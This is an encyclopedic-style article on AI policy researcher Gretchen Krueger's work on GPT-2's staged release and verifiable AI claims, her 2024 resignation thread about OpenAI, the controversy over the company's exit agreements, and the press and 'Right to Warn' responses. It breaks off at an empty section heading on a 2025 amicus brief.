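# Gretchen Krueger's X account and 2024 resignation thread on OpenAI

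## Krueger's policy work before May 2024

Gretchen Krueger is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until May 2024. On 22 May, Krueger announced the resignation in a thread on the X account @GretchenMarina, calling for better decision-making, accountability and transparency. Krueger had worked on much the same subjects since 2019, most fully in two papers about how AI developers should release their systems and how outsiders can check developers' claims.

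Before OpenAI, Krueger worked for New York City's Economic Development Corporation, which promotes business growth in the city, and for the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. Both jobs are listed in the profile *Gretchen Krueger* on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Krueger is now an affiliate. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues credit Krueger with research assistance in *AI Now Report 2018*. At OpenAI, Krueger joined Miles Brundage's Policy Research team, which studied the effects and governance of AI.

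### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in passable prose, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

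OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment, adding "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before.

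In May the company defined the experiment more clearly and called it staged release. It would publish a family of models in steps, starting with the smallest, and use the time between steps to study what people did with each one. The releases took place over nine months.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
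| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far; a model-sharing agreement for other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, full weights and a detection model |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. It later restated them.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) accompanied the August release and was revised that November. It lists its authors in descending order of contribution. Irene Solaiman is first, and Krueger is eighth of fifteen in the November version, so Krueger contributed to the paper but did not lead it.

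Staged release depends on each step producing evidence about the next. For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different kinds of users could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon other groups would build and publish similar models, what misuse it could observe or infer, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that many others could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

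Public releases could not supply evidence about the largest model, which nobody outside OpenAI had, so the company relied on partnerships. It gave four universities and institutes access to the unreleased versions and described their tasks in its August post. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated text. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin measured how detectable the model's text remained after retraining on specialised material. The Middlebury group retrained versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that they could produce propaganda for each.

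The figures that newspapers reported came from Cornell. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the better samples, to imitate how a disinformation group would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Cornell team later asked people to score text from different model sizes out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final gain as one reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound within limits, but it compares each model only with the one already released, so several small gains could add up to a large one without any of them looking alarming.

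OpenAI built a classifier that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too weak to use alone. To see why, suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both machine-written and human-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It also found that larger models' text was harder to classify, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and metadata about where a text came from.

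### Objections to withholding the model

People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, according to a commentary from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for media attention that also damaged the field's habit of openness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on whether withholding was right, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them.

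Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the most developed case against the decision in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang preferred publicity to suppression for deceptive tools because knowing that photographs can be faked at least partly protects people, whereas knowing about a bomb does not. Zhang also thought the samples were too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious actor, and worried that other laboratories would copy the secrecy. Zhang accepted a short delay before release but urged OpenAI to commit to a date.

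By August the complaints were more practical. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had built an open-source version of GPT-2. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because a language model is the best tool for detecting its own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for its staged release to help much, but saw some value in the precedent.

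OpenAI had conceded from the first day that others could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time and to have fewer groups able to publish. Some evidence suggests it achieved both. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the developers Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who had announced a public release in defiance of OpenAI, changed his mind after talking to the company and others. But Cohen's version was out by the end of August, so OpenAI gained only months.

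OpenAI's answer on countermeasures was weaker. The May release included about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, enough for outsiders to train detectors without having the model. This did not address Cohen's point, which was about the model itself, and in November OpenAI said that one purpose of the full release was to make detection easier. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered the charge of hype by saying that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would need past examples of handling high-stakes research. He said OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

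When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some online discussion of spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The result was equally consistent with the caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

### Verifiable claims

In the GPT-2 case outsiders had largely to trust OpenAI's account of its own model. The second paper takes up that problem for AI development in general. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and has 59 authors. Krueger's part was much larger here: the author note names Krueger as one of five people who contributed equally and act as corresponding authors. It adds that a name on the list does not imply agreement with the whole report, except for those five. (David Krueger, another of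 the 59, is a different person.)

More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles. The report called this useful, because a company that publishes principles concedes a standard for judging it, but nowhere near enough. Principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what they require in a given case. People outside the company usually cannot tell whether it is keeping them, and have little recourse when it is not. The report compared this with flying, where passengers board an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions around it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

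"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" examines what kind of statement an outsider could check. It defines a verifiable claim as one that could turn out to be false and that people can assess with evidence and argument, even if they can't reach certainty. "Your recordings stay on your phone while we train the model" qualifies because an engineer with the right access could find out if it were untrue, whereas "We take privacy seriously" does not. Such claims are also useful to rival developers, because a company that can confirm its competitors are not cutting corners has less reason to cut its own.

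The report recommends ten mechanisms for making claims checkable, under three headings.

| Kind | Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Independent reviewers test a developer's claims |
| | Red team exercises | People attack a system on purpose to find its flaws |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who report problems |
| | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers publish cases of harmful or unexpected behaviour |
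| Software | Audit trails | Logs record how a system was built and how it ran |
| | Interpretability | Research explains why a model gives the output it does |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training methods limit who can see personal data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips isolate data and models from intruders |
| | High-precision compute measurement | Laboratories account in detail for a project's computing power |
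| | Computing support for academia | Governments fund the machines needed to test industry's claims |

Third-party auditing is meant to check claims when the evidence can't be made public. For example, a company might say it tested a medical system thoroughly before selling it. The records that would confirm or refute this contain patients' data and trade secrets, so the company has a legitimate reason not to publish them, but it could give the same reason if the testing was poor. An independent auditor with secure access can read the records and report on the claim without releasing them. The authors suggest borrowing a method from other safety-critical industries, in which the auditor sets out the claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step.

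Other mechanisms supply that evidence. Audit trails show which tests the company ran. Measuring compute is a cruder check. If a company owns far more computing power than it reports using on the audited project, the auditor can ask what it did with the rest.

The proposal is less developed on who would conduct the audits and who would pay for them. Brundage and colleagues describe four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, several agencies within government, private expert firms, or internal audits whose results the company makes public. They do not choose among these, doubt that licensing auditors would be feasible, and recommend a task force to study the matter. They insist that private audits should add to government regulation, not replace it.

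Companies have little incentive to share incidents because the company that publishes its failures bears all the embarrassment, while its competitors benefit from the lessons. The report proposes that a neutral body collect cases under a confidentiality agreement and remove the company's name before passing them on.

One passage in the paper is especially relevant to Krueger's resignation thread four years later. It says that employees can be important in spotting unethical or unsafe practices if they know what their organisation is working on, feel able to raise concerns, and have managers who take those concerns seriously. The paper calls policies that protect channels for raising concerns "key foundations" for checking whether a company develops AI responsibly, and cites revelations about Boeing's internal culture to show the urgency. None of its ten recommendations specifically covers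 protecting these channels.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that narrow claims are the easiest to check, while the public mostly cares about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. It also notes that checkable claims may go unchecked, and that exposing a false claim may change nothing if the people it harms have no power over the company. For the last point it cites *AI Now Report 2018*, which Krueger had assisted with. The conclusion states that regulation will be necessary, but none of the ten recommendations asks for a law, and most rely on developers choosing to take part.

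### What became of the two ideas

OpenAI did not repeat GPT-2's staged release for its main models. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had done this because the income paid for research and because it could cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. The comment calls the later policy "iterative deployment", meaning putting increasingly capable systems into use and learning from what happens. This policy was gradual, like the staged release of 2019, but it did not end with the public holding the full model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023), by then at Hugging Face, listed staged release as one of six levels of access ranging from fully closed to fully open, and found that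 large companies had moved towards the closed end since GPT-2.

Work to identify models' harms before release also continued. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, includes a hazard analysis, published partly to make such analysis a norm. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) explains the method, which still required an expert to read and classify the model's outputs.

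OpenAI made those assessments of its own product. It also assessed its own models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it was using by March 2024 to rate them for catastrophic risk. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI argued that developers of the most capable models should assess them for such risks before release, but it did not call for the third-party auditing that Krueger and her co-authors had wanted a task force to explore in 2020.

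## The resignation and the thread of 22 May 2024

Krueger gave OpenAI notice on 14 May 2024 and announced the resignation on X eight days later. In between, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers publicly criticised the company, and the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been using departing employees' shares to keep them from criticising the company.

| Date (May 2024) | Event |
|---|---|
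| Tuesday 14 | Krueger gives notice. Hours later Krueger hears that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike are leaving |
| Friday 17 | Leike explains his resignation on X. Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements |
| Saturday 18 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises for the agreements |
| Wednesday 22 | Krueger publishes the thread. Vox publishes leaked exit documents, and OpenAI announces new terms |
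| Thursday 23 | OpenAI sends former employees a memo releasing most of them from the agreements |

### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He and Leike led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Sutskever had been on the board that fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". Altman returned within days, and Sutskever had hardly appeared in public since.

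Sutskever left without a complaint. In a farewell post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. On 17 May he posted a thread describing a disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over the company's priorities. He wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power it needed for its experiments.

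The complaint about compute could be checked against OpenAI's public promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, counted the news that OpenAI had not kept this promise among the company's troubles that month. On the day of Leike's thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was moving its work into other research groups.

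Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had quit in the preceding months. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He had also refused to sign the company's exit papers, which is partly how the public learned about them.

### How the exit agreements worked

On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. For many this was worth millions of dollars, because OpenAI staff often receive most of their expected pay in equity.

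According to leaked papers that Vox published on 22 May, OpenAI told departing employees in a letter that they had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Such a release is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also contained the promise of silence. Contracts usually require each side to give something of value, and OpenAI gave employees only the right to keep equity they already had.

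In practice, some people had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to go through them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the original time. Another asked for two more weeks and learned that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

One former employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he would not be able to sell it. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees who wanted to sell shares generally had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Without access to these sales, his equity would have been worth little for years. OpenAI could have imposed this penalty and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

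On 18 May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, that the exit documents should not have contained the clawback provision, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kokotajlo had said he gave up his equity to leave without signing. Both accounts can be true if he accepted that he would lose his equity under the exit documents, but OpenAI never took it.

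Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and several clauses in them allowed that company to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale. A signature does not prove that someone read every clause, but this was an unusual power for a company to have, and an employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

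OpenAI withdrew the terms in stages. After Piper's first article, a spokesperson said the company would not cancel the equity of people who refused to sign, and Altman posted the next day that it was also rewriting the documents. On 22 May he, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

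The memo to former employees followed on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it reached a majority of past staff. According to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-solicitation terms, which stop people from recruiting former colleagues.

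The reported terms did not lift the duty to keep company information confidential, so a former employee could now call OpenAI careless but might still be unable to describe what it had done. Access to tender offers also remained uncertain. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether this included people who had refused to sign.

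None of these reports states whether OpenAI gave Krueger such papers or whether Krueger signed any. Krueger published the thread four days after Altman's apology and a day before the memo. Business Insider and the other outlets that quoted the thread do not give the time it was posted, so it is unclear whether it came before or after OpenAI announced the new terms on 22 May.

### What Krueger wrote

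Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes most of the thread. CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency* quotes more of the opening post but misspells Krueger's name. Neither article describes the account, @GretchenMarina, or what Krueger had posted there before.

Krueger began by giving the date of the resignation notice, 14 May, and wrote, "I admire and adore my teammates". Krueger also thanked Brundage, Krueger's manager, for mentorship and "opportunities of a lifetime", and wrote that leaving "was not an easy decision to make". The post does not give Krueger's last day of work.

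Krueger then reported resigning "a few hours before hearing the news" about Sutskever and Leike, and making the decision independently. Without this post, readers might easily have taken the resignation as a show of support for them. The post does not establish who resigned first, since Sutskever and Leike could have told the company earlier without Krueger knowing. According to Business Insider's full headline, however, Krueger quit hours before they did.

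Krueger continued, "I share their concerns" and "I also have additional and overlapping concerns." Leike had made his concerns public by then, but Sutskever had expressed none when he left, so Krueger either knew his views from inside the company or was treating the two departures as a single protest.

Krueger then wrote that "we need to do more to improve foundational things", listing decision-making processes, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement. Krueger also asked for more care in how "we use our own technology", and for mitigations where AI affects inequality, rights or the environment. The "we" could mean OpenAI or the whole industry, though "our own technology" sounds as if Krueger was still speaking as a member of the company.

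Krueger did not define these items, at least in the posts the press quoted, so the explanations that follow describe what each usually involves at an AI company.

Decision-making processes determine who approves a new model for release, what evidence they must see first, and who can delay it. OpenAI had recently written down part of its own process in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, it was creating a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, to prepare its leaders and board for safety decisions and to maintain a fast-track procedure for emergencies. Such a group gives advice, so its influence depends on whether executives consult it before they set a launch date.

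Accountability means that a particular person has to answer for a decision to someone with the power to act on it. For example, OpenAI promised computing power to the Superalignment team. If nobody at the company had the job of delivering it, or if the person who did faced no consequences for failing, the team could only complain or leave.

Documentation is the record a company keeps for itself, including what data it trained a model on, which tests it ran, what they found and why it went ahead. Transparency is how much of this record it shows to outsiders. A company can keep excellent records without publishing any. If it keeps none, it has nothing to publish, and an auditor of the kind Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020 would have little to inspect.

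Policy enforcement could refer to two sets of rules. AI companies forbid customers from using their models for certain purposes, such as fraud, and enforcing this takes software that spots suspicious use and staff who can close accounts. They also have rules for their own employees, such as requiring certain tests before a launch. These internal rules are harder to enforce because the people checking may work for the executives who want to launch.

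Care in using one's own technology concerns how employees use the company's models. They may rely on a model to write code or sort users' complaints without checking its work, or paste confidential material into it. They may also use new models months before the public does, when outsiders have not yet tested them and some safeguards are missing.

The last item covers effects on society. A model may increase inequality by working worse in some languages than in others, or by taking work from people who gain nothing from it. It may also threaten rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, for instance when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. The environmental harm comes mainly from the electricity and water that data centres use. Mitigations include testing models on different groups of people and building models that need less computing power.

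Only this last item is far from the Superalignment team's work. The others matter for any kind of harm. For example, a company with poor records cannot show that its hiring tool treats applicants fairly or that a much more powerful system will stay under control. This is probably what Krueger meant by "overlapping".

The next post supports this reading. Krueger wrote that the concerns mattered to people and communities and could "influence how aspects of the future can be charted, and by whom". Krueger added that they should not be misread as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". Krueger did not say who was misreading them, but the words fit a long dispute among critics of AI companies. Some people who fear a future catastrophe regard present harms such as bias as a narrow problem, and some who work on present harms regard catastrophe as speculation.

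Krueger then gave a reason to care about the quarrel, writing that tech companies "in general" can disempower those who want to hold them accountable by trying to "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their power". Krueger added, "I care deeply about preventing this." The post gave no examples, but a company could do this by consulting one set of critics and dismissing another as extreme, or by making its ethics and safety teams compete for the same budget, so that each sees the other as the obstacle. Krueger also did not write that OpenAI had done this, although many readers of a thread about leaving OpenAI would naturally think of that company first.

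The rest of the thread, as quoted, is just as general. Krueger describes no incident, identifies no decision as wrong and accuses nobody. Krueger names three people, thanking Brundage and agreeing with Sutskever and Leike. Leike had at least said what his team lacked. Krueger says that OpenAI's documentation needed improvement but not which records were missing, so readers could not check the criticism or tell how serious the problem was. Krueger gave no reason for the lack of detail, which may have been due to confidentiality or loyalty to colleagues who were staying.

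Krueger also wrote that valuable work was continuing at OpenAI. Her examples, as Goldman lists them, were democratic inputs, expanding access, development of the Preparedness Framework and confidence-building measures. Democratic inputs are ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Expanding access means letting more people use or study the models. Confidence-building measures come from arms control, where rival states exchange information or set up hotlines to avoid mistaking each other's intentions. AI developers could do something similar by telling each other about accidents.

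## How the thread was reported and judged

### Press coverage

Most news reports of the thread were short and treated it as a follow-up to the departures of Sutskever and Leike. On 22 May The Verge ran a two-sentence item titled *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns*. The same evening, New York time, Business Insider published a longer story that also attributed the resignation to safety concerns.

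None of the posts that the press quoted contains the word "safety". The safety label was a reasonable inference, since Krueger had written "I share their concerns" and Leike's concerns were about safety. But she immediately added that she had "additional and overlapping concerns". Few readers would expect a safety resignation to be about inequality, rights or the environment, especially in a story that described the Superalignment team's job as stopping AGI from "going rogue".

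Business Insider printed Krueger's whole list, so anyone who read past the headline could see how broad it was. But it slightly changed the meaning of one post by reporting that people and communities shared the concerns. Krueger had called them "important to people and communities", as CIO News quoted her. The Verge left out the list and wrote that Leike and Sutskever had both quit "citing safety concerns", although Sutskever had cited none. CIO News put transparency in its headline, which was Krueger's own word but only one of the seven items on her list.

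In Fortune on 23 May, Goldman made a more serious change, writing that Krueger "suggested the company was sowing divisions" among OpenAI's ethics, safety and governance teams. The article then quoted the post, which is about "tech companies in general".

Goldman's reading has some merit. Krueger wrote the post while leaving OpenAI and had previously worked for a city agency and a university institute, so any first-hand experience of how a tech company handles its critics probably came from OpenAI. The company had also just broken up the Superalignment team. "I care deeply about preventing this" would be an odd thing to write about a purely theoretical danger.

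This is enough to justify suspicion, but not to report an accusation. Krueger wrote that companies "can" do this, and "in general" looks like a deliberate effort not to single one out. The post doesn't mention teams, and people "seeking to hold them accountable" could equally be journalists, regulators or outside researchers. Goldman quotes no employee or document to show that OpenAI had set its staff against each other.

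The remark also makes sense if it wasn't about OpenAI, because people worried about AI had been quarrelling among themselves for some time. A year earlier Wallach (2023), an ethicist at the Carnegie Council, had urged them not to let healthy scepticism turn into "a witch hunt among would-be allies and partners". Two days before the thread, Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described critics who thought doomsday scenarios flattered AI researchers' egos and that the real dangers were discrimination, scams and lost jobs. Goldman could fairly have written that Krueger might have had OpenAI in mind.

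The Verge linked the same post to "a well reported rift within OpenAI". That rift was between safety researchers and executives, but Krueger was writing about a split among the people who challenge executives, which would make things easier for the executives.

Goldman also used the thread to answer whether anyone remained at OpenAI to push for safety, which the other reports did not address. Krueger's list of continuing projects suggested that many people did. Goldman added that dozens of employees still worked on safety, and wondered whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to speak out.

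Dupré (2024) covered the thread in *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning* for The Byte, a news section of the website Futurism, and complained that Krueger had not gone into detail about the reasons for leaving. Dupré added "can't imagine why not!", presumably a joke about the exit agreements. "Cryptic" is fair if it means that Krueger gave no examples, but the thread's list is clear. Dupré read the thread as being about a lack of oversight in the AI industry, so within days one reporter had taken it as an accusation against OpenAI and another as a comment on the whole field.

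### Mowshowitz on responsibility and the new exit policy

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, paid more attention to the breadth of the list. In *OpenAI: Fallout*, a 28 May post about the exit agreements and other controversies at the company, he wrote that Krueger was pointing out failures to take responsibility across the board, and that the problems went well beyond Superalignment. He also wrote that Krueger could speak because of OpenAI's new policies.

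Mowshowitz was right about the breadth, but "failures" is his word. Krueger wrote that "we need to do more", which someone might also say of a company that was doing fairly well. He read the thread in light of other evidence for a harsher view, including the broken promise of computing power and the leaked exit papers.

His claim about the exit policy is harder to reconcile with the dates. Bloomberg reported on a message to former employees that went out the day after the thread, and OpenAI's announcement to Vox may also have come after the thread.

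Only the assurances about equity, made on 17 and 18 May, certainly came first. In his apology, Altman also invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement they had signed to contact him, and said "we'll fix that too", according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a log that a LessWrong user kept at the time. According to the log, OpenAI had not yet said whether it would release everyone from those agreements.

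How much this helped Krueger depends on whether Krueger had signed anything, which is not publicly known. If not, Krueger had made no promise of silence, and the main deterrent was the threat to equity, which Altman had withdrawn, so Mowshowitz may well be right. If Krueger had signed, the general release came a day too late, and Krueger would have needed a private arrangement or a willingness to take the risk. Leike had published his much sharper criticism on 17 May, before Altman's post, so some people were speaking out without the new policy. Mowshowitz doubted, in the same post, that OpenAI's promises were legally binding.

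### The "Right to Warn" letter and the missing specifics

Dupré's complaint about the lack of detail soon came up again about a larger group. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking publicly, they wrote, and ordinary whistleblower protections offer little help because they cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

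They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- making and enforcing no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not using vested equity to punish such criticism;
- setting up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- supporting open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not retaliating against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

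Krueger is not among the seven people who signed the letter by name. Two of the six anonymous signatories were former OpenAI employees, so Krueger could be one of them. But Krueger had already criticised the company openly, and in 2025 joined another open letter and a court filing about OpenAI by name, according to Fortune. Krueger had no obvious reason to sign this letter anonymously.

Casey Newton was disappointed by how little the signatories disclosed. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer, he pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the New York Times was about Microsoft, which some employees suspected of adding an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Newton thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to their companies' products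 and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

Newton was writing about the letter and did not mention Krueger's thread, but the objection applies to the thread at least as strongly, because Kokotajlo had made one allegation that Microsoft could deny and Krueger had made none.

Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the thin charges. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* includes comments on such agreements by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had since worked at METR, which evaluates AI models. Barnes said that a confidentiality agreement already forbids any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement agreement further restricts only criticism based on public information. She also listed pressures unrelated to contracts. A laboratory may be less keen to collaborate with a critic or may make life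 harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

Some people were still unsure what they could say after OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement agreements. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released from his but then realised that he might still be barred from revealing that it had existed. He asked the company for permission before mentioning it.

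Barnes's account would explain why Krueger did not say which records were missing or which policy OpenAI had failed to enforce, but not why Krueger left out examples that were already public. By 22 May, Krueger could have cited the exit agreements as a failure of accountability or repeated Leike's complaint about computing power. Krueger may have wanted to avoid embarrassing colleagues or to keep readers' attention on the general point.

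Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was less sympathetic to the legal explanation. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that he had expected the signatories to describe dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found them worrying about a piece of paper instead. He thought they should speak out and accept the consequences, since clever people can always find other work or write books. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson did something similar in 2026, when he quit OpenAI's safety team and published his criticism in The Atlantic. But Hammond underestimates the risk. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, pointed out that companies could sue people for damages as well as dismiss them.

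Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face whom Google had dismissed in 2021, defended the letter. She told Fast Company, in *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI*, that she had grown tired of open letters and had declined to sign some she agreed with. She did not find this one "particularly wishy-washy", because it dealt with accountability inside the companies. Hilton hoped for support from researchers on fairness and accountability as well as those who worry about catastrophe, and said the problem was not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm". Neither was responding to Krueger, but she had asked for this kind of cooperation two weeks earlier.

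Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the letter for nearly the opposite reason to Newton's, fearing that the signatories wanted freedom to reveal too much. In his view, OpenAI and its rivals had always let their staff voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He argued that if safety researchers claimed a right to disclose such information, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of the rival company Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her views on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Mowshowitz supported the letter's first three requests but thought the fourth went too far.

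By Achiam's standard, Krueger behaved impeccably, criticising the company without giving away any secrets. The absence of confidential details also makes the thread hard for outside readers to assess. Under the letter's second request, an independent organisation could examine the confidential evidence that those readers cannot see, much as the auditors that Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020 would have done.

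### Replies from OpenAI and colleagues

Business Insider asked OpenAI to comment on the thread and got no immediate reply. The story appeared the same day as the thread, so the company may have had little time to respond, but Goldman's article the next day contains no comment from it either.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike on 18 May. According to Axios, they wrote on X that the company's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They added that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this caused delays. Their assurances were about releasing more capable models and did not cover the items Krueger would add four days later, such as documentation and effects on inequality.

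On the day of the thread, executives were dealing with other complaints at a staff meeting, about the exit agreements and about a ChatGPT voice that the actor Scarlett Johansson thought resembled her own. Bloomberg reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, explained how the company had chosen the voice. Kwon apologised the next day for the "distress" that the exit agreements had caused.

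In June, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held responded to the "Right to Warn" letter by telling the New York Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also set up a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously, according to Newton. This partly met Krueger's call for accountability, although the letter's signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

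The news reports of the thread quote no reply from Krueger's colleagues, including Brundage, whom Krueger had thanked. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He was explaining his own departure, not answering the thread, but his complaint about transparency was more specific than any Krueger had made.

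## Krueger and OpenAI from 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, almost a year after the thread, Krueger took part in two attempts to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the control of its founding nonprofit. The thread had criticised OpenAI only in general terms, but now she and the other signatories objected to a particular decision and asked people with legal power to intervene.

### The amicus brief

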